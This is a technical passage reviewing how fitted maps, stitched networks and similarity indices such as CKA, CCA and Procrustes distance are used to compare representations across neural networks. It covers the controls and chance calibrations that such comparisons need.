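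Shared labels can have the same effect as a shared classifier. Ricci and colleagues compare networks that had no contact in training by using their outputs as embeddings. This works because output 7, for example, stands for the same class in each network. The confound is extreme if the representation is B's list of class scores and the fixed readout picks the class with the highest score. The readout's accuracy is then B's accuracy, so anything that makes B a better classifier would look like alignment with A.

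## How much of the accuracy comes from the fitted map

The algebra at the start showed that fitting a map with labels can be equivalent to refitting a two-class linear readout. The same can happen with more classes, and sometimes even when the map is fitted without labels.

### When a map can imitate any readout

Suppose A's readout has $K$ classes. Put its weight vectors into the columns of a matrix $W$ and its offsets into a row vector $b$. Let $V$ and $g$ be the weights and offsets of any linear readout for B, including the best one. If the map is free, one can choose

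$$M = VW^{+}, \qquad c = (g-b)\,W^{+}, \qquad \text{where } W^{+} = (W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}.$$

Since $W^{+}W$ is the identity matrix, the frozen readout now gives exactly the scores of the new one:

$$(yM + c)\,W + b \;=\; yV + g .$$

The inverse in $W^{+}$ exists only if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, so A's layer needs at least as many units as there are classes. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so $K-1$ independent differences between the columns are enough to preserve them. A ten-class readout on 512 units will nearly always have linearly independent columns.

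The weight vectors in a language model's output head can't all be linearly independent, because there are tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand units. This means there are some sets of scores that no map can produce, so the frozen head does constrain the result. But the constraint helps only if the task uses many tokens. On a multiple-choice test, only the weight vectors for the four answer letters matter, and those are almost certainly independent.

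When there are only two classes, limiting the map's rank (the number of independent directions in its output) doesn't help. If $w$ is A's weight vector and $v$ is B's best weight vector, the map $M = vw^{\top}/\lVert w\rVert^2$ has rank one and gives $Mw = v$. In the earlier example of a representation turned by 90 degrees, A's readout uses the first unit and B stores the class in its second, so this map sends $(y_1, y_2)$ to $(y_2, 0)$. A's readout then classifies all four inputs correctly, although the mapped activations no longer distinguish two inputs of the same class.

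### Maps fitted without labels

Most researchers who carry probes between language models avoid labels and fit the map by least squares, so that mapped activations of B come close to A's. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero and there are enough inputs, the solution and the weights of the carried readout are

$$M = (Y^{\top}Y)^{-1}Y^{\top}X, \qquad Mw = (Y^{\top}Y)^{-1}Y^{\top}(Xw).$$

Apart from a constant, $Xw$ contains A's scores on the fitting inputs, and $Mw$ is the weight vector from regressing those scores on B's activations. So applying A's readout to B's activations through a least-squares map is the same as training a new readout on B with A's scores in place of the labels. The same is true of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

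The result therefore depends heavily on which inputs the investigator uses to fit the map. If they are the task's own training inputs, A's scores nearly reproduce the labels, because A's readout was trained to predict them. The carried readout will then resemble a refitted one, even though the fit used no labels. If the fitting inputs are unrelated to the task, the carried readout can succeed only if B's activations track A's score on inputs where that score doesn't indicate the label, and the same relation holds on the task's inputs. Success in this case is evidence that B linearly encodes something close to A's score.

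Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used the task's own inputs. They trained a linear classifier on one company's text embeddings, fitted an affine map from another company's embeddings on the same training examples, and kept the classifier frozen. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the classifier for Google's Gemini embeddings scored 93.1% on OpenAI's embeddings. A classifier trained directly on OpenAI's embeddings scored 93.0%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the mapped embeddings preserve the original classifier's decision boundary, but a refitted readout would have given practically the same number. (The match isn't always so close. The classifier for Cohere's embeddings scored 91.7% on Gemini's, where Gemini's own classifier scored 94.5%.)

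They also tested whether the frozen classifier's confidence could separate familiar inputs from a different kind of text, which is more demanding because the map was not fitted on that text. For classifiers trained on the TREC question set, the AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.916 for one pair of models and fell from 0.954 to 0.802 for another, while classification accuracy in those pairs changed by no more than two points.

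Athanasiadis and colleagues call direct matching "overly penalizing" because it tries to match every direction in A's layer, regardless of which ones the later layers use. The regression formula also shows that this does no harm when the readout is linear and the map is fitted without regularization, since least squares then fits A's score as well as B's activations allow, whatever happens in the other directions. The objection does apply to rotations and low-rank maps, which have to fit some directions worse to fit others better. It also applies when nonlinear layers follow the map, because the map with the smallest error need not be the one that works best with those layers.

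### Layers that match the wrong partner

When several nonlinear layers follow the map, the algebra no longer guarantees that a label-trained map can succeed, but in practice it often does, even between layers with quite different roles. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of one network to every block of the other.

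Accuracy was high whenever the layer that supplied the activations came at least as late in its network, proportionally, as the layer it replaced. The researchers had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth, but the last block of one network could replace almost any earlier block of another. The same pattern appeared between larger networks with 18 and 34 layers.

Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. A late layer may still contain all the information that the receiving layers need, perhaps because little more than the class matters. Alternatively, the map may produce activations unlike those the receiving layers normally get, which happen to trigger the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared maps trained on labels with maps trained to reproduce the expected activations. The label-trained maps' outputs were usually further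 from the expected activations, but not by the large margin the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open. The maps trained on activations alone gave low accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence that label-trained maps create abnormal activations. They trained ten copies each of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a residual network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-Ti), changing only the initial weights. They then applied two sanity checks:

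- Within one network, the layer most similar to any given layer should be that layer itself.
- Between two copies of a network, the most similar layer should be the one in the same position.

The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. There were eight layers to choose from in ResNet-18 and twelve in ViT-Ti.

| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two copies, ResNet-18 | Two copies, ViT-Ti |
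|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched accuracy, task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitched accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Remaining distance, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

We can conclude little about label-trained maps in particular from the last column, since every measure did badly there. The failures within a single network are more serious. Balogh and Jelasity started each label-trained map from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is matched with itself. Training with labels then moved the maps away from a starting point that always passed the test.

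Some of these errors may come from near-ties. Many stitched networks scored almost as well as the original, so small differences in accuracy could decide which layer came first. But if a distant layer can score as high as the layer itself, a rise of a few points can't show which of two representations is closer to A's.

To test whether the maps produced normal activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's activations for CIFAR-10 pictures from its activations for unrelated images. They then gave the detector the mapped activations for CIFAR-10 pictures. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the detector couldn't tell these from the layer's normal activations, and an AUC of 1 would mean that it always could.

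With task loss matching, the AUC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though most of the stitched networks were very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers matched with themselves or with their counterparts in another copy of the network. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the mapped activations looked normal. These results support the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues couldn't confirm, but they don't show how far from normal the activations were, because a good detector can separate two sets that differ only slightly. Balogh and Jelasity also tested only image classifiers.

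They still accept a *low* score after task loss matching as evidence that two representations differ. That seems reasonable if the optimiser has found a good map, but Mai and colleagues' experiments with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 showed that it sometimes fails to find one.

### Does the best-fitting network have the right representation?

Psychologists and neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare networks with people. They often fit a linear map from each network's activations to human responses, and treat the network that predicts new responses best as the most human-like. Nobody knows the right answer for real people, so Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, replaced the people with networks:

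1. They took 20 pretrained vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which someone had seen three pictures and chosen the odd one out. For each network, they fitted a square matrix that transformed its activations so that the similarities between pictures predicted these choices.
2. They picked one of the fitted networks as the source and drew artificial choices from its predictions, with as much randomness as human choices have.
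3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch, including the source, and tested them on new pictures.
4. They counted a success if the source predicted the choices best.

Avitan and Golan repeated this with 30 random samples for each source, or 600 simulations per dataset size, at 18 sizes from 50 to 4.2 million sets of three pictures. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. They identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand sets, less than 50% with about 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million.

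Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 main components, which made all the matrices the same size. The errors therefore weren't explained by networks with more units having larger matrices to fit. The errors were also systematic. A version of CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, was repeatedly the best predictor of data from other networks, and four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting their own data.

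The fitting had apparently removed many of the differences between networks. It moved all 20 towards the similarities that people perceive, and the networks it changed most were the hardest to identify as the source. A more restricted map made the source easier to identify, but every network then predicted people's choices less accurately. Avitan and Golan describe this as a trade-off, so the map that gives the highest accuracy may be the worst choice for finding out which network's representation is similar.

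The study's numbers don't transfer directly to a fixed readout. Human choices are noisy (the best possible prediction was right about 68% of the time), and in earlier work it cites, which used noiseless activations, linear regression identified most networks correctly. The study also fitted its maps to the same kind of response that they later had to predict, so it is closest to task loss matching. But with such maps, further training could raise B's score for the same reason that CLIP's was high, by making its activations easier to fit to many different targets.

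### Controls for what a map can do

A control should measure the accuracy that the same fitting procedure achieves when the two representations share nothing relevant. Insulla and colleagues suggest stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning by the map. Hernandez and colleagues did this and found mostly low accuracy, except when they joined an early layer of a random network to an early layer of a trained one. The early layers of a random network change the picture so little that a map can undo the change. A random network is therefore a safer control in deeper layers, though even there Smith and colleagues' untrained network passed on colour patches.

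Randomising the map is a weaker control. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares a trained nonlinear map with an untrained one of the same design. A gap between them shows that fitting matters, but not how much a fitted map could achieve between unrelated representations.

**Shuffled pairs.** An investigator can also fit the map after shuffling which of A's activations goes with which of B's. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) reports this test on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 50 factual questions. With the true pairs, a ridge map from Llama to Qwen had an $R^2$ (the share of the variance it predicted) of 0.299. With shuffled pairs, $R^2$ was −0.243, which is worse than always predicting the average. So the true map depended on a correspondence between the models' responses to individual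 questions.

But a full shuffle also destroys the link between the classes in A and in B, so it can't show whether a carried readout depends on anything more than that link. Shuffling the pairs only within each class would be more informative because it keeps that link. On average, this replaces A's score for each input with the mean score for its class. With two classes, the regression described above then becomes an ordinary refitted readout trained on the labels. If a carried readout did as well after this shuffle as before, its accuracy would be no evidence that A and B match on individual inputs.

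**Arbitrary labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They call the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

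| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also learn almost any other labelling of words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore have come from making individual words easier to recognise, rather than from representing grammar better.

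One can give a fitted map the same test by fitting it so that A's frozen readout predicts the arbitrary labels. Each label must be assigned to something that recurs, such as a word. If every picture got its own random label, no map could predict the labels of new pictures, so even a very powerful map would appear to pass. Smith and colleagues' shifted digit labels meet this requirement because every 7 got the label 8.

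*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is memorisation. The objection seems fair, because selectivity shows how well a probe can memorise words, and a map that memorises poorly could still be good at exploiting colour or some other shortcut.

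In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, lower rank, smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights all improved selectivity for some settings, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not do so consistently. Lowering the rank does not remove the need to fit the map without the labels, as the rank-one map above shows.

The map also needs to be tested on new inputs, because a map with more weights than fitting examples can match those examples perfectly. Such a test isn't enough if the new inputs contain the same shortcut as the old ones, as they did in Athanasiadis and colleagues' pictures with added pixels. A stricter test is to fit the map on general material and then test it on a task not used in the fitting, as several groups have now done with language models.

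### Probes carried between language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted the maps to minimize the error in reproducing one model's activations from the other's, with a penalty that encouraged the maps in the two directions to invert each other, and used no task labels. They then trained probes on Pythia-70M, mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's activation space, and applied the probes without retraining. On average across eight two-class tasks, the probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on Pythia-160M.

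The same kind of map did less well at predicting the next word, which requires much finer distinctions. When Chen and colleagues passed Pythia-160M's mapped activations through the remaining layers of Pythia-70M, the loss was 4.21, compared with 3.60 for Pythia-70M alone.

Models from different families are a harder case. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences, then used the maps to transfer probes for two concepts between models: whether an answer to a question was true, and whether a review was positive. This gave 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model. They did not use the concept texts to fit the maps, but they did choose the strength of the probes' regularisation by what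 worked best in the target model.

The target models' own probes had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUC above 0.5, the level of random guessing, but only 65% to 79% of the separation as measured by $d'$. If a target's own probe had an AUC of 0.97, for example, the carried probe would have an AUC of roughly 0.89 to 0.93. By the formula from the previous section, the share of $d'$ kept is also approximately the cosine between the carried probe and the target's own, so the two probes were related but far from identical.

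This is much better evidence of a shared structure than a map trained on labels could give. The maps were not very accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and only 0.13 to 0.47 on the concept texts. The probes could still work because $R^2$ averages over all the activations, while a probe depends on a single direction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say that the test shows what a direction does in the target model but doesn't show whether the two representations are identical.

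They also carried steering directions, which are added to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make it more positive. The carried directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own direction. In 11 of the 12 combinations, this was a smaller share than the carried probe kept. The models therefore seem more similar in where one can read a concept than in how one can change it, although part of the loss may come from the maps.

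More flexible maps usually reproduce activations better, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven language models, using about 1,000 general conversations and no task labels. For each target layer, their map mixes all the source model's layers, in proportions that depend on the input, and then applies a nonlinear transformation. A hallucination probe worked better through this map than through simpler ones. A probe that works through such a map shows that the source model has the relevant information somewhere in its layers, but not that any one layer represents it as the target does. Restricting the map to one source layer per target layer made it worse at identifying the right activations.

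A probe may also carry over because both models contain the same easy cue. Every language model processes the words of its prompt, so a probe that mostly detects alarming words should work on almost any model. Tsatsos checked for this by training classifiers on the text alone. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model. If a carried probe does no better than a text classifier, it gives little evidence that the models share more than information about the prompt's words.

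Even with a good map, accuracy doesn't measure how similar two networks' representations are, as another experiment by Gorbett and Jana illustrates. They fitted affine maps from the last hidden layer of one language model to the last hidden layer of a second, then used the second model's frozen output head to answer 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the results for the head of Llama-3.2-1B.

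| Model that supplies the activations | Accuracy with its own head | Accuracy with Llama-3.2-1B's head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 69% |

With the head frozen, accuracy rises from 42% to 69%, and at each step it almost equals the standalone accuracy of the model that supplied the activations. As with Tsatsos's probes, resemblance to Llama-3.2-1B can't explain accuracy above that model's own 42%. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The stronger models had already computed the answer by their last layer, and the map only had to match their answer letters to Llama's.

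Gorbett and Jana found that their maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. They conclude that the models share an output space but not a way of reasoning. But Sadeghi and Becker's probes carried over at a little under half the models' depth, probably because a probe needs far less of the representation to match than an output head does.

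## Whether similarity indices can settle the question

A similarity index such as CKA does not necessarily show whether a rise in a readout's accuracy reflects alignment, even though it uses no task labels or trained readout. Harvey and colleagues prove that CKA and CCA are averages over readouts, and an average can differ greatly from the result for the one readout an investigator has tested.

### CKA and CCA as averages over readouts

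Let a task be a list $z$ of target values, one for each of the $n$ inputs. A linear readout with weights $w$ makes the predictions $Xw$ from A's activations, whose columns have mean zero. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\, z^{\top}Xw \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\, w^{\top}G_X\, w .$$

The first term is large when the predictions follow the targets. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G_X$ determines what it penalises.

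1. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights, $w^{*} = \frac{1}{n} G_X^{-1}X^{\top}z$.
2. The predictions from A are then $Xw^{*} = K_X z$, where $K_X = \frac{1}{n} X G_X^{-1} X^{\top}$. A readout fitted to B in the same way predicts $K_Y z$.
3. The inner product of the two sets of predictions, $z^{\top}K_X K_Y z$, measures how well the readouts agree on this task.
4. Suppose the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Averaged over many such tasks, the inner product is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$.
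5. Dividing by the geometric mean of each network's agreement with itself gives a score with a maximum of 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}.$$

Linear CKA and the mean squared CCA correlation differ only in the penalty, which $G_X$ determines. If $G_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty is on large weights, $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^{\top}$, and the score is linear CKA. If $G_X = \frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$, the penalty is on large predictions, and $K_X$ projects the targets onto the space that A's units span. For two layers of equal width, the score is then the mean squared CCA correlation.

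For two equally common classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the weights behind CKA point along the difference between the class means. The weights behind CCA are those of ordinary least squares, which also depend on how the activations vary within each class.

One readout tests only one task $z$ from this average over random tasks. For a single labelling of 1,000 inputs, the squared distance between the two networks' predictions can be several hundred times the average. Random tasks also differ from real ones, because in a random task the targets for two pictures of cats are as unrelated as the targets for a cat and a truck.

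The Procrustes distance has a looser connection to readouts. Take the penalty behind CKA, and scale each representation to a total variance of 1. Let $d$ be the Procrustes distance between the two, and $E$ the average squared distance between the two readouts' predictions. Harvey and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d^4}{R} \;\le\; E \;\le\; \frac{4d^2 - d^4}{R},$$

where $R$ is the effective number of directions in which $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts are close on average. If $d = 0.1$, for example, $E$ is at most 0.02.

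When $R$ is large, $E$ can be small even if the Procrustes distance is large. Suppose each layer has 100 equally strong directions and the two layers have none in common. The Procrustes distance is then at its maximum, about 1.41, but $R$ is 200 and $E$ is again only 0.02. Under the penalty, each readout can fit only a small part of a random task, so both sets of predictions are small and can't be far apart.

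### Nine shared directions

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of 256 units. The two layers share nine identical directions of activity, with the same coordinates in both, while B's other 247 directions are independent of everything in A. A's ten-class readout uses exactly the nine shared directions, the most a ten-class readout can use. It therefore gives every input the same scores on B as on A, without a map between the layers.

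If the directions within each layer are uncorrelated, CKA depends only on their variances. Let each shared direction have $v$ times the variance of each of the others. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9v^2}{9v^2 + 247}.$$

With equal variances, CKA is 9/256, or about 0.035. If the other 247 directions shrink to a tenth of their size in both networks, without changing anything the readout uses, $v$ becomes 100 and CKA rises to 0.997.

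| Variance of a shared direction, relative to the others | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA correlation | Procrustes distance (0 to 1.41) | Does A's readout give the same scores on B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.000004 | 0.035 | 1.41 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1.39 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.035 | 0.66 | Yes |

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, CCA gives all directions equal weight, and the Procrustes distance lies in between. None of these weightings depends on which directions the readout uses.

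High CKA doesn't guarantee that a readout will work, either. If a two-class probe trained on A uses one of the 247 unshared directions, it will do no better than guessing on B, even when CKA is 0.997.

The same arithmetic applies to changes during training. If B gains one more direction in common with A, and all the variances are equal, CKA rises by 0.004, from 9/256 to 10/256. The accuracy on B of a probe that uses exactly that direction could rise from chance to its full value on A. An investigator who saw accuracy jump while CKA hardly moved might wrongly conclude that B had only become easier to read.

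### Testing the indices

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They found that popular indices failed one requirement or the other.

To test specificity, they compared the layers of BERT language models trained from different random seeds. Measured by PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights correlations by their importance in the original activations, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. Changing the seed thus affected the PWCCA distance more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better, since layer 7 of the other model was closer by that measure than layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

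To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They considered an index to have detected the deletion once its distance between the altered and original layers exceeded its distance between two models with different seeds. They also trained linear probes to classify film reviews from the remaining components. The probes scored 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

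| Index | Components deleted before the index registers the damage | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA gives this result because it weights components by their squared variance. After components are deleted from a layer, CKA between the old and new versions equals the square root of the share of squared variance that remains. If a few components hold most of the variance, deleting the rest barely lowers CKA, even if it removes the information the probes were using.

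The thresholds also depend on the distance each index gives between two seeds. PWCCA gives a large one, so its result would have looked even better against a smaller baseline. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, correlating each index with differences in probe accuracy across many layers, seeds and damaged copies. The Procrustes distance did consistently well in this test. But for one set of models, no index did significantly better than chance when the standard was accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

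A later benchmark looked for an overall winner and didn't find one. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, compared 24 indices on graph, language and vision networks. They used six tests:

- whether the index follows differences in accuracy between networks;
- whether it follows differences in their individual predictions;
- whether it separates networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones;
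- whether it separates networks that rely on a planted shortcut from networks that don't;
- whether it separates networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs);
- whether it rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three areas. A rarely used index based on shared nearest neighbours ranked first for vision.

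The shortcut test matters most here because a readout through a fitted map can't distinguish a network that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't. In the benchmark's detailed examples, CKA and the Procrustes distance separated the groups perfectly for an image classifier and for a graph network. For BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and the best of the 24 indices scored 0.64, where 1 means perfect separation. An index can therefore sometimes reveal a shortcut that accuracy hides, but only with suitable inputs. The benchmark provided these by assigning the shortcut cues at random in the test set.

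In the same examples, no index had a correlation above 0.42 with differences in accuracy. The networks in that test differed only in their random seeds, so their accuracies may have varied too little for a stronger correlation to appear. Still, it would be unwise to use any of these indices to predict whether a readout will do better.

Validating an index against accuracy is also circular. If researchers trust an index because it agrees with probes, it can't be independent evidence of what the probes' accuracy means. The tests that compare networks with known differences in training avoid this problem, but they rest on the assumption that different training produces different representations. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns.

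### Similarity by chance

CKA can be high for two unrelated layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examine this problem because it affects the well-known hypothesis that representations converge as networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other text. Part of the evidence for this hypothesis was that CKA between vision and language models increases with model size.

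Suppose that both layers have $p$ units, that the units are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the two layers are independent. The true covariance between any unit of A and any unit of B is zero, but its estimate from $n$ inputs is not. Each squared estimate averages $1/(n-1)$, and there are $p^2$ of them, so their sum averages $p^2/(n-1)$. Dividing by the two normalising terms gives a CKA of roughly

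$$\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.20 if each had 256 units, 0.50 if each had 1,024, and 0.80 if each had 4,096.

In a space with very many dimensions, random points lie at almost the same distance from their centre and almost at right angles to one another as seen from it. Every pair of inputs therefore has nearly the same relation as every other pair, in both A and B. CKA compares these relations between A and B, so it gives a high similarity score.

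Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two layers share a signal, the estimate of CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider if the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value. In the example with nine shared directions of equal variance, measuring CKA on 1,024 inputs would give about 0.23 instead of 0.035.

Network depth also distorts similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score tends to be larger even if no layers are related.

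Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibrating the score against shuffled data:

1. Compute the index $s$ on the true pairs of activations.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activations in A are paired with those of a random input in B, and compute the index again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the true score with the shuffled ones, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5% of them exceed.
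4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

If the reported number is the maximum over layers, the investigator must apply each shuffle to all of B's layers at once and then recompute the maximum. In the nine-direction example, calibration lowers the measured 0.23 to about 0.03, close to the true value.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each index, they correlated the highest score across layers with the language model's capability.

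| Index | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration hardly affects the nearest-neighbour index, which is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Unrelated layers score about 0.01 (10/1,023), however wide they are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

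Even after calibration, all 204 pairs were more similar than expected by chance. This is a weak finding because two classifiers whose representations have only the classes in common would easily exceed chance similarity. As with fitted maps, shuffling only within classes would be a stricter test.

### Width or effective dimension

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenged part of this account. They give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling, for any two representations:

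$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of a network's activations along its principal components. $D$ is the effective dimension. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and is much smaller if a few of them dominate.

So the number of units affects chance CKA only through the effective dimension. In the nine-direction example, a 256-unit layer whose shared directions have 100 times the variance of the others has an effective dimension of about 15. With 1,024 inputs, its chance CKA is about 0.014, compared with 0.20 when all the variances are equal.

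This matters for claims that B has aligned with A. Although B's width is fixed, training can change its effective dimension, for instance by concentrating the variance in the few directions that separate the classes. The chance level of CKA then shifts, even if the relation between the networks hasn't changed. Suppose A has an effective dimension of 100 and B's falls from 100 to 25. With 1,000 inputs, chance CKA falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Anyone comparing CKA before and after training would need to calibrate each measurement separately.

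Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can reverse a trend. The layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small pair of models has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger pair has 0.35 and 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the larger pair now looks less aligned. They tested this on four families of language models, each paired with 17 vision models. The trends below are rank correlations between CKA and language model size.

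| Language models | Trend of the maximum CKA, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer instead of the maximum, with the same preprocessing as the original studies, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider it an open question whether whole representations converge, while Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that they do.

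Shi and colleagues fixed their predictions and decision rules in advance, then tested the role of width by reducing every model's representations to 128 principal components. If width had caused the upward trend in CKA along the BLOOMZ family, giving all the models the same width should have weakened it. The trend didn't change at the middle layer, and it weakened from 0.92 to 0.85 at the last layer.

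The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about trained networks. Gröger and colleagues' formula assumes uncorrelated units of equal variance, for which the effective dimension equals the width. They point out that among vision transformers tested on the same 1,024 images, the calibration threshold rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. But wider models in a family may also have a higher effective dimension, so this correlation can't show which of the two explains the higher threshold. The formula with effective dimension is exact and covers both uncorrelated units and trained networks, so it is the better guide to the similarity expected by chance.

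Whether the representations converge is harder to judge. The width test covered one family with five sizes and used fixed layers, whereas Gröger and colleagues' trend disappeared when they took the maximum similarity over layers. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The papers also report different results for a version of CKA with a built-in correction for chance. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while in Shi and colleagues' four families calibration changed its trend by no more than 0.06. However, Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all models, while Shi and colleagues measured it within each family.

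Preprocessing had an even larger effect than calibration. The original studies clip extreme activations before scaling each input's activations to length 1. With the chance level subtracted, the trend of CKA at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 with clipping and −1.00 without it. The nearest-neighbour index, whose trend had persisted after calibration, also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

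The nearest-neighbour index also depends on the number of inputs. For pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that the median share of common neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the index tests finer distinctions. The score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures.

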